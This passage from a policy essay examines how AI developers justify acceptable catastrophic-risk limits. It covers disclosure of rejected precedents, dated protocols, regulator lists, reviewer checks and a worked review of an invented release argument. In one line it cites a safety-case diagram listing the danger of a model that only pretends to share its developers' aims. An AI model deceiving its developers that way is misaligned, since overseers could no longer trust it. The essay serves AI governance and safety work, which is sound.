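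#### Publishing the rejected precedents

The first rule is the least demanding for everyone. In the EU, the AI Office could obtain the list by asking for the "key decisions" behind a provider's risk assessment. Making the provider publish the list would be harder, because the Code limits what must become public. California already requires developers to publish how they define their thresholds, but not the alternatives they rejected. The state also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a court would have to decide whether leaving out every strict precedent counts as misleading. The legislature could settle that question by adding a sentence to the law.

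The draft disclosure duty applies to anyone who declares the risk acceptable. If it applied only to developers that cite a precedent, a developer could avoid it by citing none and calling its risk low. The record of American rules on executive pay suggests that disclosure alone may not reduce bias in the choice of precedents.

#### Lodging the protocol first

The EU already has most of what the second rule needs, because the AI Office receives the kind of dated copy that a protocol requires. Providers that follow the Code must give the Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of approving it. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

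The timing is wrong, though, because a provider can learn a good deal about its model before it commits to any criteria. It must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model covered by the rules, and at least two weeks before release, but it has to run lighter tests throughout development. The framework must also forecast when the provider expects a model to pass the highest tier that its existing models have reached. Providers therefore set their criteria in the same document as their expectations, which a protocol is meant to prevent.

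The AI Office could fix this by asking for the acceptance criteria separately, before the main training run. It would be simpler to treat the framework for one generation of models as the protocol for the next, with tighter criteria applying at once and looser ones only after a delay. If a provider loosened its criteria in March and released a model in June, it would still have to judge that model by the old ones. Either change would probably require a revision of the Code, or at least official guidance, because the current text allows updates whenever appropriate.

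#### Using the regulator's list

The third rule follows the railway approach to explicit risk estimates, in which companies must use limits set by law. No existing power over AI is nearly that strong. Under the Code, providers should read its safety chapter together with AI Office guidance, so the Office could publish a recommended list and ask providers that depart from it to explain why. A binding list would need a firmer legal basis. California and New York would need new legislation, and the White House accord could include a list only if the companies agreed to it.

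| Draft requirement | Nearest existing power | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish rejected precedents | EU records of key decisions; California's published frameworks | a duty to list and publish the alternatives |
| Lodge a dated protocol | EU access to unredacted frameworks, with dated changelogs | a deadline before the first estimate, and limits on loosening |
| Use an official list | EU guidance on the Code | a binding legal basis, and the list itself |

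The second rule achieves the most for the effort, because the filing system already exists and regulators would mainly need to change the deadline. It would work better alongside the first, which lets outsiders see whether the protocol was one-sided from the start.

### Are the risk estimates good enough?

All three rules assume that someone will compare a risk limit with a risk estimate, but the estimates may be unreliable. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the main argument against risk thresholds for AI. There are few past accidents to learn from, and nobody fully understands why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. An estimate that uses only one side's information could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

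Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company would first define the risk it is willing to accept. It would then model how a particular AI capability could lead to deaths, and use this analysis to find the capability level at which the risk becomes too high. It would mostly rely on that capability threshold, because it can test capabilities much more reliably than the risk itself.

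Cherry-picking still matters under this arrangement. Suppose a company estimates the yearly risk from biological weapons at 10⁻⁹ for a model able to answer a graduate student's questions and 10⁻⁶ for one able to direct a whole project. A limit of 10⁻⁸ would require extra safeguards starting somewhere between those two abilities, while a limit of 10⁻⁵ would require none even for the second model. The company's policy would describe only abilities, so a lenient precedent would be harder to spot than if the company had published its risk limit. A protocol is therefore worth having even where risk estimates never decide a release directly.

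A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or control how companies make them, for instance by requiring outside assessors. A company could also split its estimate of the risk of a biological attack into stages, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, and give each stage to a different assessor, so that no assessor could easily tell what answer would get the model approved.

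Splitting the risk estimate among assessors protects against deliberate manipulation but not against an outlook they all share. Suppose an attack needs five stages to succeed and each has a 1 in 10 chance, so the whole attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If every assessor is slightly too optimistic and halves the figure for their stage, the total falls by a factor of 32, to about 1 in 3 million. The company would therefore need assessors from outside its own circle.

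Some critics go further and argue that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for anyone to foresee the harm or hold the developer responsible for it. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but answer that regulators can limit which harms count. They think thresholds make most sense for single events that cause great harm and involve no other company that could be held responsible. The precedents in dispute here mostly concern such events.

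### Keeping the list current

An official list of precedents would go out of date. Regulators revise their limits, AI may come to threaten people in ways the chosen precedents don't cover, and a list written for one generation of models could still be in force several generations later. Delay is a danger in this field. Legal 500 notes that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards companies needed were late.

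A limit on the probability of deaths needs updating less often than most AI rules. Koessler and colleagues point out that such limits don't tell companies which safety measures to use, so regulators need not rewrite them whenever the technology changes. A list of dangerous capabilities becomes outdated much faster. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. A list of precedents could follow the same timetable. Each review should apply only to future models, because otherwise a company whose model had just failed would have a strong reason to lobby for an early review.

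### Who influences the list

Giving the choice to a regulator moves the temptation to cherry-pick from the developer to whoever can influence the regulator. One lenient entry on an official list could benefit every company, which makes lobbying for it more worthwhile than bending a single company's protocol. A small regulator may also depend on the industry for expertise. The experts behind the Code praised Britain's AI Security Institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such hiring gives officials the knowledge to challenge a developer's claims, but some of them will have former colleagues, and perhaps future employers, at the companies they oversee.

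Lobbyists for a lenient list of precedents would at least have to influence a public document that applies to everyone. The regulator could follow the same disclosure rule as the companies by publishing every nomination it receives, naming the nominator and explaining each rejection. It could also use adversarial selection to compile the list. These steps wouldn't guarantee a fair list, but even a captured regulator would leave a record that a court, legislature or journalist could examine, which a company's private deliberations usually don't.

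The second draft rule is the most useful if people distrust both developers and regulators. The regulator holds the protocol and checks the date but doesn't choose the precedents, so lobbyists have less to gain from influencing it.

### A political choice

How much risk of catastrophe to accept depends on how people value lives, future generations and the benefits of new technology. Expertise can't settle that, and a regulator that published a list of precedents might disguise a political decision as a technical one. The maritime industry shows how easily this happens. According to Koessler and colleagues, its regulators calculated the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, using company revenue to measure benefits, and applied it to ships. They chose aviation because it had good data and an excellent safety record. Those reasons are sensible, but they don't show that the public wants ships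 to meet the same standard. For AI, the method would also miss scientific advances that don't generate revenue.

Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices, without saying so, whenever they release a model. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, and think the difficulty of agreeing is a reason to start early. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) likewise argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept.

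A legislature is better placed than a regulator to make the final choice. It could ask the regulator for its list of precedents and the full range of limits, hold hearings, and then vote on a number. That number might be stricter or looser than any precedent, provided the legislators said so openly. They would have to vote before companies submitted risk estimates for the models it would cover, because politicians who want a popular product on the market can cherry-pick too.

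People in other countries would still have no say in that number. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on a common list of precedents while each kept its own limit. A developer would then have to use the same comparisons to explain to every country why it considered its risk acceptable there.

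## What a safety-case reviewer could check

A rule about precedents has little effect unless someone checks the developer's argument, as reviewers do in industries that use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator. The reviewer will ask whether the evidence shows that the risk is low enough, and can also ask how the developer decided what "low enough" means.

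### Where the precedent enters the argument

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example safety case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and three claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection support it. A separate box defines "adequately safe" to mean that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, as the relevant guidance requires.

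The box contains a definition, so the diagram offers no evidence for it. This does little harm for the pump, because its maker took the definition from outside guidance. An AI developer may write its own definition, and a reviewer should then treat it as one more claim that needs support. The argument would look like this:

- Claim: the yearly risk that this model causes an event that kills a million people is acceptable.
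  - Criterion: a risk below 10⁻⁸ a year is acceptable.
    - Reason: a public body accepts an equivalent risk from industrial sites.
      - Conversion: the body's published limit becomes 10⁻⁸ for a million deaths.
      - Relevance: the limit suits AI despite differences in consent, benefit and precautions.
  - Claim: this model's risk is below 10⁻⁸ a year.
    - Evidence: capability tests, a risk model and an upper bound.

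A developer could get everything in the second branch right and still reach the wrong conclusion because the conversion in the first branch was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Hawkins separates risk arguments, which contain only steps in the causal chain to a hazard, from confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust those steps. A precedent is not a step in that chain, so its justification would belong in a confidence argument attached to the criterion. This keeps the main argument short, but a hurried reviewer may never read the confidence argument.

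Published examples for AI contain little argument for this branch. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that defines an unacceptable risk as an annual chance of at least 10⁻⁷ of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They offer the number only as an illustration and give no reason for it. HSE's withdrawn guidance on chemical sites treated a risk of 1,000 deaths as broadly acceptable below the same annual chance, but its upper limit for the same accident was 100 times higher. A reviewer would want to know whether the match is a coincidence.

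*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) diagrams an argument whose top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The claims below it are that the developer has "sufficiently controlled" particular dangers, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The diagram defines the dangers but not what "sufficiently" means.

Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in company policies in 2025, but their assessment doesn't cover the safety cases and risk reports that developers have published since, so a reviewer has to check each of those for the gap.

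### Five checks, in order

1. Compare the date of the criterion with the date of the first risk estimate. The reviewer should ask for the version history of both, including informal forecasts that staff made before training. In nuclear energy, according to Buhl and colleagues, regulators commonly comment on early drafts of a safety case, which gives them their own dated record. A criterion that came second isn't necessarily wrong, but the reviewer should rely less on the developer's choice and more on the later checks.

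2. Ask which precedents the developer rejected, and why. The reviewer can test each reason by applying it to the precedents the developer kept. A developer that drops a limit for chemical plants because "AI is not a factory" can't keep a limit for reactors without a further reason.

3. Recalculate every unit and scaling conversion from the original document. The reviewer needs to know whether the limit protects one person or restricts accidents with many deaths, whether it covers a whole site or a single hazard, and whether its publisher regarded it as a maximum or as a level too low to worry about.

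4. Remove the most favourable precedent and see whether the conclusion survives. If it doesn't, the developer has to defend that precedent on its own merits, without help from the others on the list.

5. Search for the strongest unfavourable precedent. This need not be the strictest limit, which a developer can often dismiss. A stronger one comes from a body the developer already relies on, or needs little conversion. Ideally a colleague who hasn't read the safety case does the search, because the developer's list will influence anyone who has seen it.

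The first two checks need only documents and a few questions, but they cover only how the developer chose its criterion. A developer could sign a protocol on time, explain why it rejected each of the other precedents, and still rely on a limit that has nothing to do with mass deaths.

### Conversion errors from chemical plants

Chemical engineers have made many of the conversion mistakes that a reviewer of an AI safety case should expect. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe errors they met as safety consultants. Most concern layer of protection analysis, a method for deciding how reliable a plant's safety equipment must be. A risk target that is too loose leaves the plant under-protected, while one that is too strict leads the company to buy expensive equipment it doesn't need.

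| Error | At a chemical plant | In an AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Using an individual limit for an accident with many deaths | judging an explosion that could kill 100 people only by the risk to one worker | applying 10⁻⁶ per person to an event that kills a million, which permits one every 125 years |
| Dividing an individual limit by the number of people | reasoning that 10⁻⁵ for one person means 10⁻⁶ for ten | dividing 10⁻⁶ by 8 billion to get a limit for extinction |
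| Comparing a group's risk with an individual limit | treating the chance that any of 30 operators dies as if it were one operator's own risk | comparing the chance of any death worldwide with a limit for one person |
| Using a limit for the whole site on a single scenario | letting one tank use up the entire allowance | checking biological attacks alone against a limit for all catastrophes |

The first and last errors make a system look safer than it is, while the middle two demand more safety than the original limit did. Dividing by the number of people is wrong because each of the ten workers still has a personal limit of 10⁻⁵, however many colleagues share the danger. Kent's scaling of the British radiation limit comes close to this mistake. It avoids the crudest version only because he first assumed five deaths per accident.

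For the last error, engineers usually make the target ten times stricter, assuming that a site has about ten similar hazards. Stanley and colleagues call this a very generic rule of thumb. An AI developer that used it would need to explain why its model has ten ways to cause a catastrophe rather than three or fifty.

Averages can also understate the risk to the people in most danger. Suppose an accident would kill six operators and four maintenance technicians. If 30 operators and eight technicians take turns being exposed, each technician's risk is two and a half times each operator's, even though more operators would die. A developer that spreads the risk of a biological attack evenly over 8 billion people similarly understates the danger to anyone who lives in a likely target.

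A developer also has to choose which part of an official scale to aim for. Stanley and colleagues suggest a target midway between HSE's upper and lower limits for existing plants, and the lower limit, which is ten times stricter, for new plants. Existing plants get the looser target because old equipment is expensive to replace. An AI developer could claim that target by describing each new model as an update to an existing system, even though the reason for it would not apply.

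A final number can be plausible even when the steps behind it are wrong. Stanley and colleagues found assessments in which several errors had cancelled out, leaving a nearly correct result. Their own paper also contains a slip, where the text divides a target of 1 in 10,000 by ten and gives 1 in 10,000, although the table below it has the correct figure of 1 in 100,000.

### A sample review

Suppose a reviewer receives the following extract, invented for this example, from a developer that wants to release a system called Model R.

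> Releasing Model R poses an acceptable risk. We estimate a 1 in 50,000 chance per year that someone will use the model in a biological attack that kills a million people. With 8 billion people alive, this adds 1 in 400 million to each person's yearly risk of death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, so Model R is 400 times safer than that standard requires. Standards in other industries support this conclusion. The American nuclear safety goal, applied worldwide, would allow an event of this size once in 250 years, and NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on each mission. We adopted these criteria in September after reviewing international practice.

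The reviewer asks for the dated records and the review of international practice, then reports five findings.

1. Date. The developer's staff circulated their first forecast of the biological risk in March, six months before the company adopted its criteria. The developer could have chosen the criteria to fit the forecast.

2. Rejected precedents. The extract mentions none. The developer's review of international practice also considered HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, and dropped it because it "applies to industrial sites". This objection is fair, but the developer kept a goal that applies to nuclear reactors.

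3. Conversions. The arithmetic is correct, but HSE's figure of 1 in a million protects individuals. Used for an event that kills a million people, it would permit an average of 8,000 deaths a year. The extract also leaves out cyberattacks and loss of control, and gives a best estimate without an upper bound. NASA's figure applies to one mission with a volunteer crew, so it can't be converted into a yearly limit for the public.

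4. Most favourable precedent. Without HSE's individual limit, Model R still meets the nuclear goal by a factor of 200. This is weak support, because the nuclear goal is also an individual limit stretched over the whole world.

5. Strongest unfavourable precedent. HSE's limit for 50 deaths converts to 10⁻⁸ a year for a million deaths, even if every death counts equally. The developer's estimate is 2,000 times higher. It is also 200 times higher than the converted British limit for transporting dangerous substances, which is one of the most lenient official limits on large accidents.

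The reviewer concludes that the developer has not shown the risk to be acceptable. The developer could reduce the risk or argue openly that the model's benefits justify a looser limit than regulators set for other large accidents. It cannot claim that Model R meets HSE's standard.

The developer could reply that the fifth finding extrapolates a limit for 50 deaths to an accident 20,000 times larger. That is a weakness, but the conversion would have to be 2,000 times too strict to change the verdict. The fourth check, removing one precedent, reveals little when the developer has chosen several with the same flaw. Model R passed it, so a reviewer who relied on that check alone would have approved a bad argument.

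### Are safety cases one-sided?

The sample developer collected precedents that supported release and left out one that didn't. Critics say safety cases encourage this. Their main example is a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, said 40% of the risks in the safety case were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

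*The Nimrod Review* (2009) blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. People had in effect treated the aircraft's own past as a precedent. An AI developer would make the same mistake by arguing that a new model must be acceptable because earlier models had caused no catastrophe.

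Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because they were written to argue that equipment was safe instead of to find what might make it unsafe. He also complained that auditors checked process rather than substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint earlier, telling the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

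Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has made this criticism more generally. As Hawkins summarises it, engineers who start from the conclusion that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. The problem grows when they write the case after finishing the system, because by then everyone wants it approved. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

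Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases are especially prone to this problem because they focus on the decision to release a finished model. They point out that aircraft engineers rely on design decisions made over years to reduce the danger, and don't consider a plane safe merely because test planes haven't crashed. AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. If they also write the acceptance criterion at that late stage, they will choose its precedents after they have the test results.

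*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety cases can't replace risk models because they don't themselves estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. Without such an estimate, a reviewer has nothing to compare with a limit from another industry. The paper outlines an alternative in which independent experts audit the developer's risk model and the regulator compares the model's results with a limit set in advance, so the regulator rather than the developer would have to justify the precedent behind that limit.

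Defenders of safety cases accept some of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only ever write the case at the end, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases and described them as invaluable when used properly. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

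The best argument for safety cases is that people can challenge written reasoning. Buhl and colleagues argue that an explicit case exposes gaps and shows opponents exactly where they disagree. This is particularly true of precedents, because a manager who privately thinks "this is no worse than nuclear power" never has to say which nuclear limit they mean. The developer of Model R named the limit, so the reviewer could refute the comparison with a few lines of arithmetic.

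Engineers can also build objections into the case. In Hawkins's method, the developer stops after each level of the argument to look for rebuttals, which are evidence that a claim is false, and undercutting challenges, which show only that the argument doesn't support a claim that might still be true. In the sample review, the third finding undercuts the comparison with HSE, while the fifth is evidence against the claim that the risk is acceptable. Some safety engineers call such challenges defeaters and record each one with its resolution, so a reviewer can see which doubts the developer considered. Others write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

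Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to draw attention to danger. One proposal for AI would have reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The ministry's decision is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that adding a risk case would fail for AI, where a developer has much more freedom to choose its own standard of safety.

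A developer can record weak objections and leave out strong ones, so a list of defeaters doesn't replace the reviewer's own search. In a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson wrote that review "will not solve the problem when our analysis methods are inadequate". This applies most to the estimate of AI risk, which no reviewer can yet verify. The criterion is easier to check, because the limits are public and the conversions are short.

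### What lets a reviewer insist

A reviewer can ask a developer for the precedents it rejected, but a developer in a hurry may refuse. A contract, a company policy or the law can give the reviewer the power to insist.

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys, according to Buhl and colleagues. A government department or hospital buying an AI system could similarly refuse to pay until the supplier justifies its acceptance criterion. This would need no new law, but it would protect the public only if the buyer cared about harm to people outside the contract.

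A company can give its own review team the power to block a release. An internal team sees more than an outsider would and can start earlier. But the managers who gave it that power can take it away, often when a competitor is about to release a similar model. Reviewers would be harder to overrule if they reported to the board and the company had publicly promised to publish their objections.

Reviewers have the most power when the law requires their approval. Buhl and colleagues note that in industries such as nuclear energy and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a facility. Regulators also typically set the objective the case must meet. For AI, the EU can demand a developer's reasoning, but no regulator has set a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that when developers choose their own objectives, reviewers should assess the choice.

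British chemical companies may also set their own criteria, but in practice, according to Stanley and colleagues, they usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's. An AI buyer or regulator could adopt the same rule by publishing one default limit and its conversions. A developer could still use other precedents, but would need the reviewer's agreement before relying on any that produced a looser limit.
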